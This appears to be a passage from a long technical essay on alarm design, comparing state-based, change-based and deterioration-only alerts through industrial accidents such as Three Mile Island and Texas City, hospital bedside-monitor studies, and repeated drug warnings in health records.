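Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm set at 80%. The table follows it through one cycle.

| Event | Level | Horn | Line in the alarm list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 70% | Silent | None |
| The level passes the limit | 81% | Sounds | Flashing |
| An operator acknowledges the alarm | 82% | Stops | Steady |
| The level keeps rising | 95% | Silent | Steady |
| The level returns to normal | 78% | Silent | Disappears |

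The horn sounds until an operator *acknowledges* the alarm, usually by pressing a key. The line then stops flashing but stays in the list until the level is back below 80% (or a little lower, if the alarm has a deadband). If the level falls that far before anyone has acknowledged the alarm, most systems keep the line until someone does, so that a brief problem doesn't go unnoticed.

The horn sounds while a reading is past its limit and no operator has acknowledged the alarm. Each new alarm needs its own acknowledgement. An acknowledged alarm stays in the list until the reading is back within its limit. The list is therefore state-based, while the horn is change-based. More exactly, the horn is deterioration-only, because it starts when a reading goes from normal to alarm, but not when the reading returns to normal.

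This combination avoids two problems of the agent that checks the web server. The horn keeps sounding until someone responds, so nobody has to catch a single message, and an operator can read the list to see which old faults remain.

One remaining gap is that the alarm has only two levels of severity, so a tank at 95% looks and sounds the same as a tank at 82%. Engineers often add a second alarm at a more extreme limit, called a high-high alarm, with its own horn and line. The other gap is that an acknowledgement applies to the alarm, not to a particular operator. Operators on the next shift find a steady, silent line that somebody else acknowledged, and they may not know how that person understood the problem.

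### Standing alarms, re-alarming and shelving

A *standing alarm* is one that stays in the list because its condition has not cleared. Under the standards, it becomes *stale* once it has stood for a long time, for example more than 24 hours. Some standing alarms come from real faults awaiting repair. Others come from a broken sensor, equipment that is out of service, or a limit that suits normal running but not a start-up.

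A standing alarm makes no noise, so its effect on an operator's workload is easy to overlook. EEMUA's guide gives a formula for alarm workload, *W* = *R* × *T*, where *R* is the rate at which alarms arrive and *T* is the average time an operator spends on each. If one arrives every minute and takes 30 seconds to deal with, alarms take up half of the operator's time. The formula has no term for standing alarms, which take up time by lengthening the list an operator has to search when something new happens.

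Excessive alarms also affect how far people trust the system. *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, quotes a standard handbook on preventing industrial losses. According to the handbook, the most common defect of alarm systems is having too many alarms that stay active for too long, and operators come to disregard many of the signals and may even disable the alarm devices. The note also describes the gas plant at Longford, Australia, where explosions in September 1998 killed two people and injured eight. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day.

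A *re-alarming* alarm sounds again, typically after a set interval, if the condition persists after someone has acknowledged it. The repeat is meant to keep people from forgetting the problem. This helps with a serious fault that someone should be working on, but it is a poor way to handle a broken sensor, because each repeat interrupts the operator with a reading that everybody knows is wrong.

For such cases the standards allow *shelving*, in which an operator removes an alarm from the list for a limited time. When the time runs out, the alarm comes back, and if the reading is still past its limit, the horn sounds as it would for a new alarm. For instance, an operator could shelve the alarm from a broken sensor until the end of the shift, so that the next operator has to acknowledge it.

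Shelving differs from switching an alarm off because it has a time limit. A technician who disables an alarm during a repair can forget to enable it again, and nothing on the screen will show that it is missing. The targets in IEC 62682 therefore allow no suppression outside approved methods. But even when an alarm is properly shelved, the operator gets neither the horn nor the line in the list. If the tank with the broken sensor really overfills in the meantime, the operator has to notice some other way.

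In these terms, a monitor that sends a message only when things get worse, and keeps no list of current problems, shelves every problem with no time limit as soon as it has reported it.

### Limits and field counts

The Energy Institute gives EEMUA's recommended limit as nine standing alarms on average. IEC 62682 counts only stale alarms and recommends fewer than five on any day, with a plan for dealing with those that remain. It also suggests that an average of about 144 new alarms a day at each operator's station, or one every ten minutes, is very likely to be acceptable, and that about 288 a day is the most an operator can manage.

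The Energy Institute's note sets EEMUA's limits beside figures from working plants. The last row of the table below gives the average time an alarm lasts, calculated from the other two rows by dividing the average number of alarms standing at any moment by the number that arrive per day. This calculation uses Little's law from queueing theory and assumes the system is in a steady state.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
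|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Standing alarms | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Average duration | 1.5 hours | 1.0 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.9 hours |

Plants in every group had about four to eleven times the recommended number of standing alarms, but the average alarm lasted about as long as the limits imply, or less. On these figures, plants have too many standing alarms mainly because too many alarms go off.

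The same average duration can describe two very different situations. The 50 standing alarms in oil and gas could come from 1,200 daily alarms that each last an hour. They could also be 45 alarms that never clear, plus five at any moment from 1,200 daily alarms that each last six minutes. An engineer would look for alarms to remove or limits to change in the first case, and for 45 outstanding repairs in the second. A count of stale alarms, such as the one in IEC 62682, distinguishes the two cases.

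The note credits its figures to Matrikon, a company that sells alarm software, but doesn't give their date or the number of plants. Matrikon's customers may have had worse alarm problems than most plants. The figures are reasonable evidence that many plants were far over the limits, but we can't infer much from them about the typical plant.

An older survey had a clearer method. Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson studied chemical and power plants for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which published their findings in 1998 as contract research report 166. They used site visits and questionnaires, according to Honeywell's *Synopsis* of a conference on alarms. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998), an article on the same survey, warns that a poor alarm system can cause operators to miss critical events, and that this has contributed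 to several major accidents. EEMUA based much of its guide on their report.

*Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) cites the report and EEMUA's guide for an industry average of two to four alarms every ten minutes, or 288 to 576 a day. The low end of that range is the maximum manageable rate under IEC 62682.

The Energy Institute also describes a case from the report, in which a petrochemical plant averaged one alarm a minute. Nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week, or about every 11 minutes. Thirty alarms were permanently active. The company reviewed its alarms, removed a quarter of them and changed another 15%. The number of standing alarms fell from 30 to eight, a drop of 73%, but the rate of new alarms fell by only 26%. A plant can therefore get below EEMUA's limit for standing alarms while its operators still receive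 about 1,070 new alarms a day.

Before alarms can be removed, someone has to decide which ones are useful, and operators disagree about that. Bransby and Jenkinson's report included a questionnaire in which operators rate each alarm as requiring action, requiring a check, worth noting, of little use, or a nuisance. Atkinson tested it on qualified operators from one British plant, using a simulator so that everyone faced the same alarms in the same order. Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in one exercise, and six rated 23 in another.

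He measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when people agree no more than by chance. The results were 0.175 and 0.196, and researchers usually require at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The 13 operators used all five ratings for one alarm, which five of them said required action and one called a nuisance. The groups were small, but the disagreement matters for shelving, which depends on one person's judgement. An operator may shelve an alarm that a colleague on the next shift would have acted on.

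Ships have the same kinds of alarms in their engine rooms and on their bridges. For Schliemann-Haug's study, the ship-inspection body Lloyd's Register sent researchers to 15 ships run by ten companies, in some cases for as long as 14 days. They interviewed 65 officers and gave them questionnaires, collected more than 12 years of alarm logs, and recorded alarms on the bridges of two modern sister ships during similar voyages.

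Schliemann-Haug found that neither maritime regulators nor ship-inspection bodies require anyone to justify each alarm or to stay below a maximum alarm rate. He argues that adding an alarm to a ship is cheaper than finding out whether it improves safety. A builder who adds one "just in case" doesn't have to attend to it when it sounds.

The earlier field studies he reviews include one from 2007 by Rødseth and colleagues of alarms on ships. On a 40-hour cruise-ship voyage, the engine room had 370 alarms, about nine an hour, and 42% of them required nothing from the crew. When a tanker lost part of its electrical power, its crew received 206 alarms in the first 115 seconds, or nearly two a second. In the experiment by Stanton and colleagues, people began to miss their targets at one a second.

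### Three Mile Island

A shift supervisor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania testified after the 1979 accident there that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. On 28 March that year, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, opened as designed when the pressure rose but failed to close when it fell. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Much of the reactor's core overheated, and later inspections showed that about half of it had melted.

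A light on the control panel misled the operators, because it showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The temperature of the discharge pipe was a better clue, since the pipe carries away whatever comes through the valve and heats up if the valve leaks. But the valve, or another one nearby, had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the operators were used to a hot pipe.

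| Temperature of the discharge pipe | Significance |
|---|---|
| 130°F (54°C) | Above this, a procedure required operators to close a block valve, which shuts off the relief valve |
| About 198°F (92°C) | A reading in the logs from before the accident |
| 200°F (93°C) | According to an emergency procedure, a sign that the relief valve is open |
| About 230°F (110°C) | The shift supervisor's recollection of readings during the accident |
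| 285°F (141°C) | The highest recorded reading during the accident |

A state-based alarm at 130°F would already have been active for weeks when the valve stuck open, so the further rise would not have changed it. A deterioration-only monitor would have done better. If it had last reported 198°F and sent a new alert for every further 20-degree rise, it would have sent four alerts on the way to 285°F, at 218, 238, 258 and 278°F.

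It is less certain that the operators would have acted on the alerts. The shift supervisor knew that the pipe was hotter than usual, but he thought this was because the relief valve had opened at the start of the incident, as it was meant to. He expected the pipe to take some time to cool. A valve that opens and closes properly heats the pipe at first, just as one that sticks open does, so a deterioration-only monitor could send the same alerts in both cases.

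The difference appears later, when the pipe cools after a normal opening but stays hot if the valve is stuck. By then a deterioration-only monitor has stopped alerting in both cases, because a temperature that stays high is not getting worse. A state-based alert with a limit above the usual leak temperature, such as 220°F, could have repeated until the pipe cooled. The most useful rule for this pipe would probably have been to alert on the rise and again if the temperature was still high some minutes later.

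Operators would also have had to pick out any alert from many others. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed.

Before the accident, a rule that alerts only on deterioration would also have made it easier to ignore a leak that people already tolerated. The monitor would have used the leak as its baseline and treated a pipe at 198°F as normal, although the procedure called for action at 130°F. If the operators had followed the procedure and closed the block valve, the relief valve could not have drained the reactor when it stuck.

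The hot pipe was one of many contributors to the accident, but the worst damage followed from the operators' separate decision to cut back the emergency pumps. The pumps had started automatically to replace the lost water, and the operators reduced their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they believed the system was filling up. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open. Their training had not prepared them for such an event, although relief valves had stuck open nine times before at reactors from the same manufacturer. In one of those cases, 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant, operators had made the same mistake with the pumps, and no one had told other plants how to avoid it.

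### Texas City

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who explained away the pipe's temperature when it was a true sign of trouble, the operator at BP's Texas City refinery trusted a false level reading on 23 March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes what happened as workers restarted a 170-foot (52-metre) tower that separated liquid hydrocarbons into lighter and heavier products.

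The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot range, and a reading of 100% meant a level of nine feet. One alarm used this transmitter and was set at 72%. A second alarm had its own switch, at a height equivalent to about 78%.

The night shift began filling the tower shortly after 2 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09, and somebody acknowledged it. The second alarm failed to sound, and nobody noticed. The crew stopped filling when the transmitter showed 99%, but the liquid was actually at 13 feet, four feet above the top of the transmitter's range.

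The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. with the reading at 97%. The operator kept the valve at the bottom of the tower closed, so liquid flowed in and almost none flowed out. As a furnace heated the liquid, the reading slowly fell. The transmitter worked by buoyancy, and once liquid covered it completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density, which decreases with heat.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level according to the reading | Actual level |
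|---|---|---|---|
| End of filling on the night shift | 99% | 9 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Between 11:16 a.m. and 1:04 p.m. the liquid rose 91 feet while the reading fell by 15 points. At about 1:14 the liquid spilled over the top of the tower. Some of it escaped from a vent stack like a geyser and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at about 1:20. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

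A deterioration-only monitor on the level would have sent nothing to the day shift. If it had alerted first at 72% and again after every further rise of five points, the night shift would have received six alerts as the tower filled, the last at 97%. From 9:51 the reading only fell, which would have counted as an improvement.

A change-based monitor might have made matters worse. With the same five-point step, it would have sent three messages during the day, at 92%, 87% and 82%, each reporting that the level had dropped. The operator already believed the level was falling, because in his experience it fell as the tower warmed up, so every message would have reinforced his mistake.

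Only the state-based rule gave a correct signal, because the reading never went below 72% and the first alarm stayed active until the explosion. If the alarm had sounded again every hour, the day operator would have heard it eight times before the tower overflowed. But he already knew about it and remembered seeing it acknowledged. Operators deliberately filled the tower beyond the alarm's limit at every start-up, because they expected the level to drop later and wanted to protect the equipment downstream. Repeating an alarm does not help operators notice a real problem if it goes off at every start-up and never requires a response.

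A perfectly accurate transmitter would not have rescued the deterioration-only rule. With the liquid far above its range, the transmitter would have shown 100% all day, and a reading at the top of its scale can't get any worse. The same problem can affect any monitor whose measurements have a maximum. (Several instruments at Three Mile Island also went off their scales during the accident.)

The second alarm was supposed to guard against a bad reading from the transmitter. The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, requires an alarm that counts as a separate layer of protection to have a sensor independent of the one whose failure it guards against. The second alarm did have its own switch, but it failed. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the operator mistook its silence for confirmation that the level had really dropped. Researchers distinguish this reliance on silence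 from compliance with alarms.

The two instruments had contradicted each other all morning. The second alarm should have been on whenever the level was above about 78%, and the transmitter showed 78% or more throughout. Comparing the two would have shown that at least one of them was wrong, but nobody had told the operators the second alarm's limit, and it did not appear in their procedures, training materials or control data.

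Other measurements did get worse. At 12:41 p.m. the tower's pressure rose to 33 pounds per square inch because the rising liquid was compressing the gas above it. A deterioration-only monitor on the pressure would probably have sent an alert then. The crew noticed the rise without an alert but blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier start-ups. They opened a vent and reduced the heat a minute later. The operator also began to open the valve at the bottom of the tower, but no liquid flowed out until 12:59. By then the hot liquid was expanding so much that its level kept rising even after more was leaving the tower than entering it.

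The clearest evidence was in the flow of liquid. At 10:10 a.m. about 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower. If that rate held from 9:51 until 12:59, about 2,600 barrels (110,000 US gallons) went in. A faulty meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving when there was probably no flow at all, but even with this false figure, a running total would have shown about 2,100 barrels more entering than leaving. Like the CUSUM test, a running total adds up differences that look ordinary at any one moment, and it would have kept growing while the level reading fell.

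The control system did not calculate this balance. It showed the flows into and out of the unit on separate screens, so the operator would have had to remember one figure while looking up the other. HSE had recommended adding such balances, where appropriate, after explosions in 1994 at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where the operators also lacked one.

Better alarms would have removed only some of the causes at Texas City. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was also running two other units. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency. The previous shift had logged only one line about the filling. Operators had reported before the start-up that the transmitter needed repair, but supervisors postponed the work because they thought there was too little time. A glass gauge that should have let workers see the level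 directly had been too dirty to read for several years. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near trailers close to the unit during its start-up.

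## Bedside monitors in hospitals

A bedside monitor uses sensors on the body to measure a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Like the list in a control room, it is state-based. Patients in intensive care often have abnormal readings for days, so a limit that suits most people can keep their monitors sounding almost continuously.

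### How a monitor raises an alarm

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) describes the monitors in the operating rooms of a Helsinki hospital. Each monitor averages the patient's oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, over the last 12 seconds. The alarm sounds if this average stays below 90% for five seconds. The averaging and the delay both filter out brief dips.

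The alarm continues until the reading recovers or someone presses a button. One button silences the alarm but leaves it on the screen, and another acknowledges it and switches it off. In most control rooms, an alarm does not end by itself when the reading recovers. Staff in Helsinki silenced or acknowledged 19% of 6,571 alarms, and 28% of the alarms lasted less than ten seconds.

The most dangerous conditions have *latching* alarms, which keep sounding until somebody silences them. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, give the examples of asystole, in which the heart stops beating, and ventricular fibrillation, in which its main chambers quiver and pump no blood. Latching lets staff notice an event even after it has ended, but a patient brushing their teeth can set off a false alarm that also keeps sounding.

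Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that can last for days or be permanent. One patient in the study by Drew and colleagues had it persistently during a six-day stay, with a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The hospital's default alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced 15,296 alarms for the rhythm and 15,433 for the rate, a combined 211 an hour. Without a deadband, a rate this close to its limit can keep setting off new alarms. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent text message, but left both settings unchanged.

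### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

That patient was one of 461 whom Drew and colleagues studied in March 2013, in five intensive care units with 77 beds at the University of California, San Francisco. They recorded all 2,558,760 alarms over 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse within earshot of two beds would hear 374 a day, well above the IEC 62682 maximum of 288 for a control-room operator.

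The patient with atrial fibrillation accounted for about 8% of the audible alarms, assuming that all 30,729 sounded, as the default settings provided.

Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. They could see seven traces of the heart's electrical activity, while the bedside screen showed two. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms separately, they agreed on 95%.

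One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, or 45%. The patient's heartbeats looked small on most of the traces, so the monitor missed beats and reported pauses. This makes the overall rate of false alarms less representative than the size of the study suggests. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

Many of the other false alarms also came from a lasting condition in the patient. In bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical pathways makes each beat look wide on the trace, and the monitor can misclassify an ordinary rhythm as one that starts in the lower chambers. The nurse scientists recognised these cases by comparing the trace at the time of the alarm with the patient's usual trace, whereas the monitor applied a general rule to every patient.

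True alarms often needed no response either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers that can be fatal, but treatment guidelines call for drugs only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, which left 168 true alarms. Only 12 of these alarms were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more. Those 12 episodes were all life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

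A 30-second delay would therefore have removed 93% of the true alarms, but staff would have lost half a minute in every cardiac arrest. Drew and colleagues reject a delay that long. A 10-second delay would have removed 85%, and the monitors would still have reported all 12 long episodes.

### Alarming at the start and end of a rhythm

Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm for atrial fibrillation only when the rhythm begins and when it ends. When it begins, a nurse needs to check how the patient is coping and whether to start treatment. While it continues, staff already know about it, and if the patient's atrial fibrillation is permanent, they aren't trying to end it.

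This is a change-based rule. A deterioration-only rule would leave out the second alarm, but an improvement can also require action. When the heart's rhythm returns to normal, a clot can travel from the heart to the brain, so staff need to check the patient for signs of a stroke.

Drew and colleagues based this recommendation on their study of the alarms and did not test it on patients. It would work only if the monitor could detect that the rhythm had continued. If the monitor lost the rhythm for a few seconds, it would report an end and a new beginning, unless it waited before declaring the episode over. The patient could also get worse while the rhythm stayed the same, for example if the heart rate rose from 135 to 170, so the rule needs a separate limit on heart rate.

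Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor help nurses set that limit. If a patient's heart rate averaged 135, an on-screen message would prompt the nurse to consider raising the limit from 130. Once treatment had brought the rate down to 90, a second message would give the nurse the option of restoring the old limit. Otherwise, a limit of 150 that suited the patient on Monday could hide a relapse to 145 on Thursday.

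### Four attempts to reduce alarms

Boston Medical Center ran a six-week pilot on a unit for heart patients. According to Linson (2014), in *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue*, only "warning" alarms had preceded life-threatening rhythms there. The hospital raised these to "crisis" alarms, which require an immediate response, and nurses adjusted the settings for individual patients. *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%* (Becker's Hospital Review) adds that the hospital widened its heart-rate limits and introduced an audible alarm for atrial fibrillation.

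Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed 17 default alarm settings in a 20-bed Texas intensive care unit for transplant and heart patients and retrained its nurses. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* compares the ten weeks before the change with the ten weeks after.

*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) studied a 56-bed medical intensive care unit for two months before and two months after the unit installed Alarm Advisor, a program that looks for standing conditions. If staff silence the same alarm five times in half an hour, or a reading spends more than 20% of that time past its limit, a window opens on the monitor where the nurse can change the limit. The program never changes a limit by itself.

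In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) at the Mayo Clinic tried to reduce oxygen alarms for newborns, most of them very premature. They targeted alarms that stopped without anyone silencing them. During an hour of observation, 128 of 131 such alarms had needed no action from staff. Over five rounds of changes, they widened the alarm limits from 90–95% to 86–97%, lengthened the alarm delay from 10 to 20 seconds and tried a new sensor.

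| Project | Alarms before and after | Staff response | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Medical Center | 87,823 and 9,967 a week | Not timed; a manager reported better response | No harm attributed to the changes |
| Sowan and colleagues | 87.9 and 59.2 per patient per day | Not measured; nurses' attitudes barely changed | Not measured |
| Ruppel and colleagues | 3.82 and 3.64 per bed per hour (targeted types) | Not timed; nurses who had recently seen an urgent alarm go unanswered fell from 44% to 25% | No alarm-related harm in either period |
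| McCauley and colleagues | 14 and 5 per patient per hour (targeted type) | Not timed; staff who had seen a delayed response went from 37% to 34%, within chance | Time in the target oxygen range was 50% in both periods |

All four projects reduced the number of alarms, though none had a comparison group, so other changes on the unit could have contributed. None measured how quickly staff responded, so they don't show whether fewer alarms lead to faster responses.

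The Boston reduction was by far the largest. James Piepenbrink, who ran the hospital's clinical engineering department, says in PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* that staff also responded more, because every alarm that sounded now required action. This is plausible, but he gives no figures.

Hospitals disagree about which alarms should make a sound. A Boston hospital made accelerated ventricular rhythm, a fairly slow rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart, a crisis alarm so that nurses would be sure to see it. Drew and colleagues, whose hospital made the same alarm silent, object that the rhythm needs no treatment. In their study, 95% of the 4,361 alarms for this rhythm were false, and none accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

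In the Texas unit, the number of alarms per patient fell by a third, but the nurses' opinions hardly changed. Nearly all still said that nuisance alarms were frequent and disrupted care. One possible reason is that about nine-tenths of the reduction came from types of alarm that the unit had switched off, mostly for extra heartbeats. Blood-pressure alarms, the most common type, fell only from 38 to 34 per patient per day, and oxygen alarms rose slightly. The project could also have missed a modest improvement in opinion, because only 24 nurses completed both surveys and Sowan and colleagues counted a change in attitude as meaningful only if at least eight nurses reported it.

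With Alarm Advisor, by contrast, the targeted alarms fell by less than 5%, or about four per bed per day, yet fewer nurses said that alarms disturbed their work. The program may not explain either result, because 70% of the nurses rarely or never saw its window. Patients in the second period were also sicker, and Ruppel and colleagues suggest that sicker patients move less and so cause fewer false alarms. Sixty-six nurses answered the first survey and 44 the second, but only 28 answered both, so the change in opinion may partly reflect who replied. At least one author worked for Philips, which makes the program.

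The program did not reduce oxygen alarms. The unit had already lowered its oxygen limit to 88% and lengthened the delay to 15 seconds. *Reducing Safety Hazards*, an overview from the US government health agency AHRQ, cites a study in which this combination cut alarms by more than 80%. Even with these settings, the unit's monitors gave about 26 oxygen alarms per bed per day.

Lehet, Lopez and colleagues tried a similar approach on four general wards with heart monitoring in 2021. When a patient had more alarms than the unit's average, they messaged a nurse's phone so that the nurse could adjust that patient's alarm limits. The total duration of alarms fell significantly. The approach makes sense if a few patients cause a large share of the alarms, as in San Francisco.

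It is harder to say which change helped the babies at the Mayo Clinic. Four of the five rounds used the same alarm limits, 88–97%, and differed only in the sensor and the delay for low oxygen. They gave these numbers of alarms per baby per hour:

| Delay for low oxygen | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 | 8 |
| 20 seconds | 6 | 8 |

The longer delay cut alarms by 40% with the old sensor and made no difference with the new one. Each figure comes from only 30 days of patient data, and the mix of babies changed between rounds, so much of the pattern could be due to chance. The combined reduction is better supported, because there were still six alarms an hour when the team checked again months later with the old sensor.

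The Mayo Clinic team was the only one of the four to report a continuous measure of the patients' condition. The babies spent half of their time in the target range of 90–95% both before and after the changes, which is reassuring but incomplete. With the new lower limit, a baby could stay at 87% for hours without an alarm. The share of time in range also doesn't show whether the time outside the range shifted from too much oxygen to too little.

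The absence of reported harm in the other projects is weak evidence of safety, because serious events are rare. Ruppel and colleagues found no alarm-related harm among 659 patients after the change, but by the usual rule of thumb for a 95% confidence limit, the true rate could still be as high as one patient in 220. Drew and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research on delays for counting the alarms removed without measuring the effect on patients.

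Researchers can use patients' records to study how staff respond, without timing them at the bedside. A 2025 study, *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration*, divided records into eight-hour periods and tested whether staff took more clinical actions in periods with more minutes of abnormal vital signs. Eight-hour periods are too long to show how staff respond to a single alarm, but the same method could show whether staff on a unit with fewer alarms still act when patients get worse.

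### Trends and levels in vital signs

The projects above changed how often monitors sound, but hospitals also have to decide what monitors should measure. A heart rate of 110 could matter because it is high or because it has risen from 80 since the morning. Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019) write in *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* that the best way to monitor and interpret vital signs is still unclear.

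The largest comparison here is by Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson (2016), in *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration*. They used records of 269,999 admissions to five hospitals over five years. In 16,452 of these admissions, the patient had a cardiac arrest, moved to intensive care or died. They used 60% of the data to build statistical models that predict these outcomes, and the other 40% to test them.

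They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who doesn't. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect model.

A model that used only current vital signs reached an AUC of 0.74, and adding trends raised it to 0.78, so most of the accuracy came from the current values. Trends helped most for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading), where they improved the AUC by 0.05.

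The type of trend made a difference:

| Information added to the current value | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Slope over earlier readings | +0.013 |
| Lowest value so far | +0.012 |
| Change since the previous reading | −0.002 |

Adding the change since the previous reading made the models' predictions slightly worse. Churpek and colleagues tested the models on new patients, and a measure that is mostly noise can reduce accuracy in such a test.

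The difference between two readings is a noisy measure of change. If each reading varies by chance, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 5, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1. A straight line fitted to six evenly spaced readings estimates the change per reading with a standard error of only 5/√17.5, or about 1.2. A blood pressure that falls by 3 points at each reading would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance using two readings, but fairly clear from a line fitted to six.

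These results are evidence against a deterioration-only monitor that compares each reading with the previous one, since that was the only comparison in the table that didn't help. A monitor that stores the lowest blood pressure or oxygen reading keeps more useful information. But the study tested what each trend added to a model that already had the current value, and did not test alarm rules. A sudden collapse would still show up as a large change from the previous reading.

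The level of a vital sign and its change can also be informative at different times. *Prediction of In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest in the Intensive Care Unit* compared 24 hours of readings from patients who had a cardiac arrest with readings from patients who did not. The cardiac arrest patients' vital signs got steadily worse only in the last several hours. But throughout the 24 hours, their systolic blood pressure averaged 12 points lower than the other patients', and their resting heart rate was nine beats a minute higher. A monitor that alerted only on change would have missed that difference for most of the day. A fixed limit could easily have missed it too, because a 12-point gap between group averages is small enough to leave many of the patients within normal limits.

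People can assess trends themselves instead of relying on an alarm. *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms* describes a surgical ward where patients wore wireless sensors with no alarms, and nurses were supposed to assess the trends once a shift. They recorded an assessment in about 80% of shift reports and found 13 abnormal trends. Five of these led to an electrocardiogram, after which doctors started or adjusted medication for three patients. Another led to a diagnosis of pneumonia. Two patients needed a second operation, and both had shown an abnormal heart-rate trend, although it was not the only reason they were transferred to intensive care.

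This arrangement avoids alarm fatigue, but a patient who deteriorates just after an assessment may wait hours for the next one. It also depends on nurses knowing what a worrying trend looks like. In *Nurses' experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward*, nurses said they relied on the preset limits as a guide and found it hard to interpret unusual trends that stayed within them.

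## Repeated reminders and drug warnings in health records

A bedside monitor measures a patient continuously, but medical records software checks its rules only when a clinician does something, such as opening a record or prescribing a drug. If the patient is due for a vaccine, a reminder appears. If the record lists a drug that could interact with the new one, or an allergy to the new one, a warning appears, and the clinician must change the order or *override* the warning. Both kinds of alert are state-based, so the reminder returns at the next visit if the patient still hasn't had the vaccine, and the warning returns with the next prescription.

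### Repeats among 112 clinicians

Ancker and colleagues measured how common these repeats are and whether clinicians who get more of them respond less. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary-care centres in and around New York City. These clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year.

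For the median clinician, 26.2% of reminders and 31.8% of drug warnings were repeats. (The paper's abstract has these the other way round, but its results and discussion agree with each other.)

The median clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. For each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats, acceptance was 10% lower, for example 18% instead of 20%. That share was below 16.5% for a quarter of the clinicians and above 35.1% for another quarter. The same relationship implies that acceptance is about a third lower at 35.1% than at 16.5%. Acceptance was also 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, but the number of visits a clinician handled made no difference.

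The result for drug warnings was weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so repeats could hardly lower the rate further. Acceptance fell by an estimated 16% for each five-point rise, but the confidence interval included no drop.

Ancker and colleagues also recorded what clinicians did with a repeat, depending on how they had answered the first alert:

| Answer to the first alert | Later reminders overridden | Later drug warnings overridden |
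|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 87.9% | 99.9% |
| Accepted | 51.9% | 58.4% |

If the software had never repeated an overridden drug warning, clinicians would have lost one useful prompt in every thousand repeats, compared with about one in eight for reminders. A reminder can be worth repeating even when the first answer was sensible, because a patient who refuses a vaccine in March may agree to it in October.

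### Repeats as a cause or a result

The study compares clinicians with each other and does not test the effect of removing repeats. Repeats may wear clinicians down so that they accept fewer reminders, but low acceptance can also produce repeats.

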